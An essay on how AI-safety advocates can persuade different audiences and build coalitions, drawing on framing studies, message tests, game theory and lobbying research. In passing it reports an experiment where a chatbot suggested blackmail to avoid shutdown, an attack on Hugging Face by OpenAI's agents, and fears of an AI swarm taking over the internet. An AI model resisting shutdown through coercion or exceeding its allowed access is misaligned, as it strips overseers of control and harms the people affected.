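Feinberg and Willer (2013) had reported a similar result with 308 people in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*. Appeals to protect nature usually focus on harm and care. When the appeals focused on contamination and purity instead, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In a later review, Feinberg and Willer (2019) considered moral framing an effective tool of persuasion, especially in politics.

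The evidence has weakened since then. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) ran a preregistered study, committing to their plan before collecting data. Their 705 American participants read either a plain environmental message or one that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. None of the three appeals narrowed the political gap more than the plain message, either in people's intentions to conserve or in their willingness to receive more information. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Voit and colleagues (2026) failed in two studies to reproduce the result of a 2016 experiment that had presented conservation as patriotic.

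One possible explanation is that some messages mention a value without arguing that it supports the request. Kim and colleagues asked people to protect nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country" but did not explain why a patriot should see recycling as loyal.

Researchers also guess wrong about what people value. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 3,455 participants that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages about climate change that matched a person's actual top value worked modestly better, while messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. The study is a preprint, but its findings fit those of the systematic review *Framing Morality*, which reports that moral appeals work best when they match the audience. The review also reports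 that appeals with no moral content sometimes do as well or better, and that some moral appeals drive people away.

These experiments were about subjects other than AI. Opinions on AI are less settled than opinions on climate change, so an advocate may meet less resistance. She should still ask the members of a congregation what worries them before she writes a speech about purity. If Reinero and colleagues are right, many conservatives will respond best to the argument most advocates would have made anyway, an ordinary appeal to protect people from harm.

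### What a message test can show

The Seismic Foundation, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its AI concerns, has also tested which arguments might get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four random messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a typical respondent saw every message about three times.

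Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children had the most consistent scores, and Trippenbach and colleagues regard child safety as a concern of both parties.

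The method gives a clear ranking because respondents have to pick both a "most compelling" and a "least compelling" message each time. But this also means the scores balance out and some themes must end up at the bottom, so the ranking doesn't show whether all 18 messages might have moved people to act, or none of them. Nobody checked whether respondents went on to sign a petition or call a representative, and the test didn't measure what they would ask for if they did. Someone alarmed about jobs may want money for retraining and have no interest in a ban on superintelligence.

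Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result when they write that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, since they report that people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. They are campaigners, but the result is hardly flattering to them, because fear of catastrophe brought them to the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Nuclear war fits this theory poorly, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected both public opinion and policy. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, AI catastrophe could become easier to imagine as incidents accumulate, such as the break-in at Hugging Face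 by OpenAI's agents nine months after the test.

### Why a popular measure can lose votes

In various polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what humans can) is "broadly popular". But in David Shor's polling, voters ranked many other issues above AI.

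People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and a poll usually covers one question at a time. In an election, they choose between candidates who differ on dozens of subjects, and most will base their vote on something other than AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of voters favour a pause and 30 per cent oppose it. Only 2 per cent of the supporters would switch their vote over it, but 10 per cent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who endorses the pause gains 1.4 per cent of the electorate (0.70 × 0.02) and loses 3 per cent (0.30 × 0.10), so she may be wise to keep quiet even if she knows the pause is popular.

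Now suppose campaigners persuade 5 per cent of the supporters to vote on the issue. The candidate gains 3.5 per cent, and endorsing the pause becomes worthwhile even though nobody has changed their mind about it. A campaign that already has a majority may therefore do better by making its supporters care more than by looking for new ones. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly settle it, which in Washington currently favours the technology lobby.

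### Republicans and believers

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Republicans to see AI safety as their own cause. "MAGA voters support safeguards," he told Shapira. He says companies that Americans already distrust have told them that AI will take their jobs and might even kill them. His appeal combines concern for survival with concern about jobs and resentment of big technology firms. Steinhauser also points to politicians whom conservatives already trust, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, and expects the party to remember them as "prophets".

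Shapira tried to help by becoming a Republican voice himself. He has voted for both parties, and he announced that he was a Republican when he thought AI safety was becoming too closely tied to the Democrats. He was open about the timing, and a lifelong Republican who heard his explanation might not find him a very convincing fellow party member.

Conservatives may need less persuading than advocates expect. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) links conservative views to greater wariness of AI that makes important decisions, though the study predates ChatGPT. Advocates should still be careful about which worries they appeal to. Messages about weapons are popular with Trump voters, but people who come to see AI mainly as a weapon may well conclude that America must have it before China does. Complaints that chatbots are biased towards the left are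 also a poor basis for an alliance, because a company could resolve them by changing its chatbot's politics.

Steinhauser's wife Randan leads the Alliance's Faith Coalition. The couple are active Catholics who homeschool their five children, so she shares many of the values she appeals to. "We believe that humans were created in the image of God," she told Shapira, and she asked whether people who want to honour God must "stand up and fight for humanity". She bases the case for survival on a duty to God, so it could reach even a believer who trusts God to prevent extinction.

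However, her argument gives believers a value and a speaker they trust, but it doesn't establish which policy to support. Someone could agree with it and still think the best way to honour God is to build AI that cures diseases. To win that person's support for a pause, she would also have to explain why delaying those cures is acceptable.

Shapira's links accompanying the interview include *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on humanity in the age of AI. The title, Latin for "magnificent humanity", suggests an appeal to human dignity more than to survival. Few authorities would carry more weight with a Catholic audience. Southern Baptists have no particular reason to defer to a pope, though, so a coalition of churches will need speakers from each tradition.

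### Workers and parents

Advocates usually appeal to workers on grounds other than survival. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. About 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Pay was only part of the worry, and people in focus groups also talked about respect and being replaceable.

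Yet in the same focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs seldom thought of the threat as political, and many felt it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for campaigners, but unions are well placed to address it because they turn private worries about work into joint demands. A union organiser can tell a warehouse worker that his colleagues share his worry and that they have a contract to negotiate, whereas an AI safety advocate has no contract to offer and usually no experience of warehouse work.

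Parents worry more about what AI may do to their children's relationships. In the five-country survey, 52 per cent were concerned that their child might befriend an AI, and 69 per cent that the child might start a romance with one. The survey came before news reports about Adam Raine, whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction, but rose in August 2025, when such stories were in the news.

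The appeal to children's safety and family life reaches well beyond parents. Respondents aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about children, and people without children ranked the theme second. An advocate can honestly say that the same companies are building both the chatbots and the more dangerous systems.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

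One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the first group's ratings differed from the control group's.

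| Rating | First test | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February 2024) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so some differences would have appeared by chance. After they corrected for this, the only differences that remained statistically significant were the two increases in the first row and the February increase in the second. The fall in the bottom row, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger June study. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

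The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates Hoes and Gilardi's findings when it takes them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is closer to what the study measured. Participants answered questions just after reading a few headlines, and they didn't have to give anything up to worry about one more thing. But a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a newspaper has only so many reporters. Critics who fear that attention to extinction will crowd out attention to discrimination in those places could still be right.

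The result is good news for coalitions because advocates can talk to voters about extinction without making them care less about an ally's cause, at least in the short run.

### Honesty between audiences

An advocate can honestly talk to a union about jobs and to a church about the image of God, as long as both arguments are true and neither audience would feel cheated if it heard the other argument. Most people support a law for several reasons and don't list them all every time. But an advocate deceives people if she hides her main reason from those who would want to know it before they gave their support, or if she describes only part of what she wants.

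Suppose an advocate asks parents to support rules on chatbots for children. If the bill also limits the size of every new AI model and she doesn't mention it, she has deceived them about what they are supporting. If the bill contains only the chatbot rules, but she privately hopes that legislators will get used to regulating AI and go further, the case is less serious, because the parents still get exactly what they supported. She should tell them about her hopes if they ask, and she should tell any organisation she wants as a long-term ally without being asked.

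The Alliance for Secure AI shows how difficult this can be. Brendan Steinhauser told Shapira that its mission was to prevent harm "so that we can reap the benefits of AI". In November 2026 the Alliance went to court to stop the development of new models. These positions can be consistent, since someone may want to stop development now and enjoy the benefits later, and there is no sign that Steinhauser misled anyone. But a Republican who had joined to support "guardrails" could fairly ask whether he had understood the full demand.

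Concealment is also likely to fail. In a public paper, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about everyday concerns to build demand for measures against AI's larger risks. They add that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They deserve credit for their openness, but an opponent could quote that line to any parents' group that had not heard about the danger. Plenty of opponents are looking for such material. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

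Campaigners who use popular video makers face a similar problem. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's *SciShow* received 1.8 million. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He is a trusted speaker who does not share his sponsor's central belief, and his openness about this keeps the arrangement honest. Another video maker, Drew Spartz, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Spartz had found the detail in Anthropic's paper, but viewers who clicked because they thought an AI had killed someone would have reason to trust the next warning less.

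An argument can be true and persuasive but still be a bad one to use. In one of their 2015 experiments, Feinberg and Willer wrote an article in favour of universal health care that described uninsured Americans as unclean and diseased. Conservatives who read it rated their support for Obamacare 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who read about fairness. But an uninsured ally who read it might reasonably leave the coalition. Feinberg and Willer suspect that people sometimes avoid reframing because they don't want to endorse an argument they disagree with, which is a sensible concern. An atheist advocate can explain why AI might concern Christians, but should let somebody like Randan Steinhauser say "we believe".

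### What to say first

Advocates who lead with extinction are usually giving their real reason, so they have little to hide. Extinction also fits their demand for a ban on superintelligence better than job losses or child safety do, because the ban would not cover most of the chatbots that children use or the systems that would take most of the jobs people expect to lose soon. People who join out of fear of extinction are less likely to leave once Congress has passed a child-safety law.

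Some listeners respond well to warnings about extinction or loss of control. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He dropped the technical vocabulary and started saying "I think we might all die", and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people then wanted to hear more. Randan Steinhauser hardly followed AI until about two years before her interview. The idea of building something that humans could lose control of made her want to tell everyone. These are anecdotes from people who already agree with the message. But a campaign needs only a few volunteers like Steinhauser, and an argument that ranks last with the average respondent might still be the best way to find them, which the Seismic test could not have detected.

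The main argument for leading with nearer concerns is that they attract more supporters. A senator who counts letters will count those from people worried about jobs like any others. Nearer concerns also reach audiences that would not watch a video about superintelligence. Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator whose followers are about 70 per cent women, talks about AI mainly through work. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab thinks AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement. Transformer notes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

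The researcher Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement built this way would end up with simplistic slogans and misguided proposals. PauseAI US has a partial answer, which is to welcome people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Its demand stays the same whatever their reasons, but a member who joined over data centres may still lose interest when the pause does nothing about the one near their home.

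The concern an advocate should raise first therefore depends on the measure. For a bill on children's chatbots, she can talk about children throughout. For a ban on superintelligence, she can open with jobs, but she has to raise the loss of human control before she asks for a signature, because concern about jobs alone does not justify such a ban.

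## Allies with opposing interests: AI companies and rival governments

Unlike pastors and parents, who may need persuading, many of the people who build AI already believe it could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to build it. Governments can be in a similar position. American and Chinese officials all want their countries to survive, but each side fears what will happen if the other reaches superintelligence first.

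### A game between two builders

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two companies or governments that both want to survive can still race to build superintelligence. Each player chooses whether to stop developing it or to build it. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same ones.

| | The other player stops | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
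| Build | 3 | 1 |

Both players do best if both stop. If both build, they cut corners to keep up with each other, and each gets a payoff of only 1. A player that stops alone gets 0 because it faces the same danger and also loses the race.

Suppose one player thinks the other will stop with probability q. Stopping is then worth 4q on average, and building is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so the player should stop if q is above one half. Two players who would both much rather stop may therefore race because neither expects the other to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone.

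Now let building alone be worth 5 instead of 3. Building is then worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is always more than the 4q from stopping. Trust no longer helps, because even a player certain that the other will stop gets 5 by building and only 4 by stopping. Both players build and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A player who builds here hopes to win the whole contest, which is a stronger incentive than the money that free-riders saved in the experiments on shared disasters.

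The 3 could become a 5 mainly if a player believes the winner will control what it builds. Suppose building alone is worth 10 to a player who keeps control and nothing to one who loses it. A player who puts the chance of keeping control at 30 per cent values building alone at 3, and one who puts it at 50 per cent values it at 5. At 40 per cent or more, no promise from the other side is enough to make a player hold back. Two leaders could therefore agree about their rivals and about how terrible a catastrophe would be, but still choose differently because one is more confident that engineers can keep AI under control. This creates a problem for safety researchers, because making AI look more controllable also makes building it alone more tempting.

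A penalty solves the problem in both versions. If somebody can take 2 points from any player who builds, each player does better by stopping, whatever the other does. National law can impose this penalty on companies, but not on rival governments.

### What the Cold War enemies agreed on

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages. Neither had to give up any weapons, and neither could gain much by cheating, because the line was useful only while both ends worked.

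The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required more, but mostly of states without nuclear weapons, which promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, though the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. The superpowers could agree to the treaty while remaining enemies because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

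A treaty on the same pattern would let the United States and China develop superintelligence while stopping everyone else. That would help little if the main danger is that those two countries lose control of their own systems. The SALT agreements are a closer comparison because they limited the superpowers' own missiles, starting in 1972. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to SALT and says he thinks such a limit is only just possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

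An agreement between rival governments to limit AI would be harder than SALT in two ways. First, the superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images of a data centre don't show what its computers are training. Second, by 1972 each side could destroy the other several times over, so a few hundred more missiles offered little prospect of victory. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive has much more to gain by cheating.

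### Talks between Americans and Chinese

Chinese and Western scientists began to talk about AI safety before their governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others ruled out AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction or deceives its developers.

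These meetings are evidence that people outside California also fear losing control of AI. They may also make each side think the other is more likely to stop. But the scientists cannot commit their governments, and the red line on self-improvement is loosely worded. A company that uses AI to do most of its research could claim to comply because its staff still approve and assist.

When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) applauded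 the White House for the incident hotline but still described coordination with China as something for the United States to pursue.

The incident channel is like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, and it doesn't set either side back in the AI race. The channel and the dialogue don't limit what either country may build.

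### "China will build it anyway"

Some Americans who object that China will build superintelligence anyway would be glad to stop but do not expect China to. Others would build it even if China stopped, because they think America could control it and would benefit from having it alone. An advocate can find out which view someone holds by asking whether they would support a halt if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too. If they would, she can discuss verification, and if not, whether anyone could control superintelligence.

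The same fear of China also leads people to support opposite policies. Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei uses it to argue for blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, because he thinks this would keep America far enough ahead for its companies to be careful.

In the game, Amodei's export controls would raise the payoff for stopping alone, because a rival without chips could not quickly take advantage. If that payoff rose from 0 to above 1, a player in the first version should stop whatever the other did. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls must also keep chips from rivals, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and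 delays Claude update* (2026) reports fears that the chip-maker Nvidia's most advanced products have already reached Beijing.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If he is right, the payoff for building alone is far less than 4, and a government that understood this would have no reason to want superintelligence.

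He relies on enforcement as well as understanding. He wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home and seek agreements with other countries. They would back these agreements with "credible deterrence" and verify compliance through the West's control of the chips needed for training. He wants a group of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to make sure nobody else builds superintelligence.

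This answers the objection in principle, since deterrence is the penalty that the game lacks, but the details are less developed. The power to withhold chips is mainly useful for punishing cheating, not detecting it, although a seller could demand inspections in return for chips. This leverage would also weaken as China made better chips of its own. Deterrence between nuclear powers is dangerous if one wrongly suspects the other of cheating, which is another reason for a hotline.

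### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies pose a different problem for advocates because they may support a safety rule to make money. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In parts of the American South, the law closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the law on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

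A law can be good even if bootleggers profit from it, but problems arise when they influence how legislators write it. In 1977 Congress in effect required all new coal-fired power stations, even those burning low-sulphur coal, to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and mining companies in the eastern states wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let power stations switch to cleaner western coal, often more cheaply.

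AI regulation could also favour large companies over small ones. If compulsory tests cost a hypothetical $50 million per model, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by applying the rule only to the most powerful systems. But a rule that slows everyone down by the same amount also protects whoever is ahead when it begins, and that effect is harder to avoid.

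Competition law makes the first game harder to escape, because competitors would have to agree to hold back a product, and antitrust law is normally meant to prevent such agreements. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult, and Infobae reports that he would need an antitrust exemption from the American government.

### A letter from inside the companies

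In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that describes almost exactly this game. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

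A copy of the statement from late July lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge", meaning that people who are privately worried learn that others are too, and know that the others know it. In the first game, that could be enough to raise q above one half.

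The employees asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a weaker request than CNN's headline suggests, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Some doubted that anyone should use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). He signed because he would rather plan ahead than panic.

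The employees' modest request made signing easier, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement had in 2023. But the employees went further than that statement by naming a task for a government. Some of them run the research that such tools would restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the employees' statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN.

### Speed limits and ceilings

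In his September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

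Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this falls short of endorsing the plan.

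In Part 2, Amodei says he wants legislation that would allow unsafe models to be blocked, require companies to meet higher safety standards before they train more capable models, and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow at most about 26.

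A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Instead of a speed limit, they propose a ceiling on how much smarter than people superintelligence should be, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". This is an unusual warning from the heads of an AI company, and it counts against the belief that turns the 3 into a 5.

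They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published.

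The proposal also does not say who would enforce the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a threshold that a company has to justify crossing is a kind of limit. But OpenAI's leaders have made such suggestions for years. In 2023 they proposed an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy (DailyAI, *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*), and they have built several generations of models since.

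### Valuable allies or a cartel?

Some advocates are delighted to have the companies' staff on their side. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi called the July statement the most important open letter in years and said it raised his hopes of survival. People who build AI can explain the danger with more authority than any campaigner, because senators cannot accuse a company's chief scientist of not understanding the technology.

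Other advocates think the companies' plans are too weak to count as help. Miotti argues that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Casar, who wants a ban, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Miotti goes too far, because a delay would help if researchers used it to learn how to keep control of AI, or if governments used it to negotiate. The real disagreement is about whether they would use the time that way.

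In Yandle's terms, Bannon was calling the companies bootleggers when he accused them of building a cartel. According to Scripps News, he also said they wanted to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, Reason's Matthew Petti (2026) argues instead that many researchers and company leaders sincerely believe in superintelligence, and that this belief is leading them to put AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge and of tools to defend itself.

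The two criticisms call for different answers. If Bannon is right, advocates should check whether each clause of a bill would profit the companies. If Petti is right, checking the companies' motives is a waste of time, because sincere people can also write a law that favours a monopoly. Petti's argument is strongest against licences that only a few large firms could get. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would stop those firms too, although somebody would still have to police everyone else's research.

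### How to tell sincere support from self-serving support

A company that supports a rule only for profit will probably lose interest if the rule costs it more than it costs its rivals. It will probably also prefer voluntary commitments to rules with penalties. The two companies that have published the most detailed proposals have mixed records on these two points.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
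| Has it accepted a cost alone? | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September |
| Can outsiders check its conduct? | Evaluators inside the company, free to publish unfavourable findings | Promised similar evaluators |
| Does it want binding rules? | Yes, with power to block training or deployment | Asked for national rules in September but left enforcement open in November |
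| Would it stay liable for harm? | Yes, even if it followed the new rules | Supported a state liability shield, according to a critic |

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic and OpenAI gave up by slowing down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". But he announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and its shares rose by 8 or 9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of why they rose, but it hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice. OpenAI paused after a string of incidents that would have made it awkward to carry on. Its leaders say that the pause made them lose ground to competitors whose standards they could not check.

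Liability is a better test, because a company seeking protection would usually want a law that shields it from lawsuits and overrides stricter state rules. Amodei asks for the opposite on both. He also asks for tougher action against distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one), which would protect Anthropic's own products, though the proposal could still be sincere.

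OpenAI asked Congress in September to require testing of itself and its competitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Yet jeanne-s, a critic with a personal website, writes that the company backed a state bill in 2026 to limit AI labs' liability for critical harm. She also reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that lobbies against AI regulation. Brockman may have changed his mind since then, but his next political donations should be more reliable evidence of that than another essay.

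Advocates can accept a company's support for a bill without knowing whether the company is sincere, because the bill's penalties would restrain an insincere company too. They should be more careful about who drafts the bill. The organisers in New Orleans kept the industry out while they wrote their declaration. A campaign could likewise exclude companies from drafting a bill and still welcome any that endorse the finished text.

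## Whether mixed coalitions change laws

Political scientists have tried to measure whether unlikely alliances win more often in legislatures than ordinary ones. They often do, but it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the coalition and how much from choosing a popular cause.

### What studies of lobbying have found

Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) follows advocates for the poor, who have little money for lobbying, through the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996. She argues that they made up for their lack of resources by working with very different organisations, which brought other kinds of resources and gave legislators information about who supported what.

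For example, in a dispute from those years, the House wanted to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Women's groups thought the rule would punish women for having children, and anti-abortion groups feared it would lead to more abortions. Both lobbied against it, and the Senate removed it. But the allies' victory was only partial. The final law let states decide whether to adopt the rule, and many did. It also ended the federal guarantee of cash aid. A study of one reform can explain how diverse coalitions operate, but it cannot measure how much they help.

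*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017), a dissertation that Lorenz later turned into a *Journal of Politics* article, covers many more cases. Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up. Lorenz argues that committee leaders don't want to waste time on bills that will fail later, so they look for signs that a bill could pass, such as support from many different industries and causes. The article tests this with organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills and finds that committees favour bills with diverse supporters. However, most bills that committees take up still don't become law.

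*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions got the policy they wanted on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on issues where many lobbyists were active, but less successful where few were. Junk argues that when many lobbyists are active, politicians worry about a backlash against any decision without broad support, and that this pressure makes coalition members work together better. When few are active, members still have to make the effort to co-operate, but gain little from it.

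AI is now a high-salience issue by this measure, because Junk counts lobbyists' activity rather than public concern. Her results therefore favour the advocates' strategy, though 122 coalitions is a small sample to divide by both diversity and salience, and none of them was American.

Dwidar (2021) studied American government agencies in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* and got a partly different result. She analysed comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation, but not those of bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when an issue was less salient, whereas Junk found that diversity helps on salient issues. The officials who write rules are not elected, so they may care more about expertise than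 about a show of political unity. Agreement between Sanders and Bannon might impress a senator, but an agency writing tests for AI models would probably learn more from a joint comment by engineers, auditors and civil-rights lawyers.

### Popular causes attract unlikely allies

None of these researchers could assign coalitions to bills at random. An organisation chooses which bills to support, and it may prefer those that look likely to pass. An invented example shows how misleading this selection can be.

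Mixed coalitions can appear to help bills pass even when they have no effect, if they form more often behind popular bills. Suppose that, with or without a mixed coalition, 40 per cent of popular bills pass and 10 per cent of unpopular ones do. Out of 100 bills of each kind, mixed coalitions form behind 60 popular bills and 10 unpopular ones. Of the 70 bills with a mixed coalition, 25 pass (24 popular and one unpopular), or 36 per cent. Of the 130 without one, 25 also pass (16 popular and nine unpopular), or 19 per cent. A researcher who did not know which bills were popular would conclude that mixed coalitions nearly double a bill's chances.

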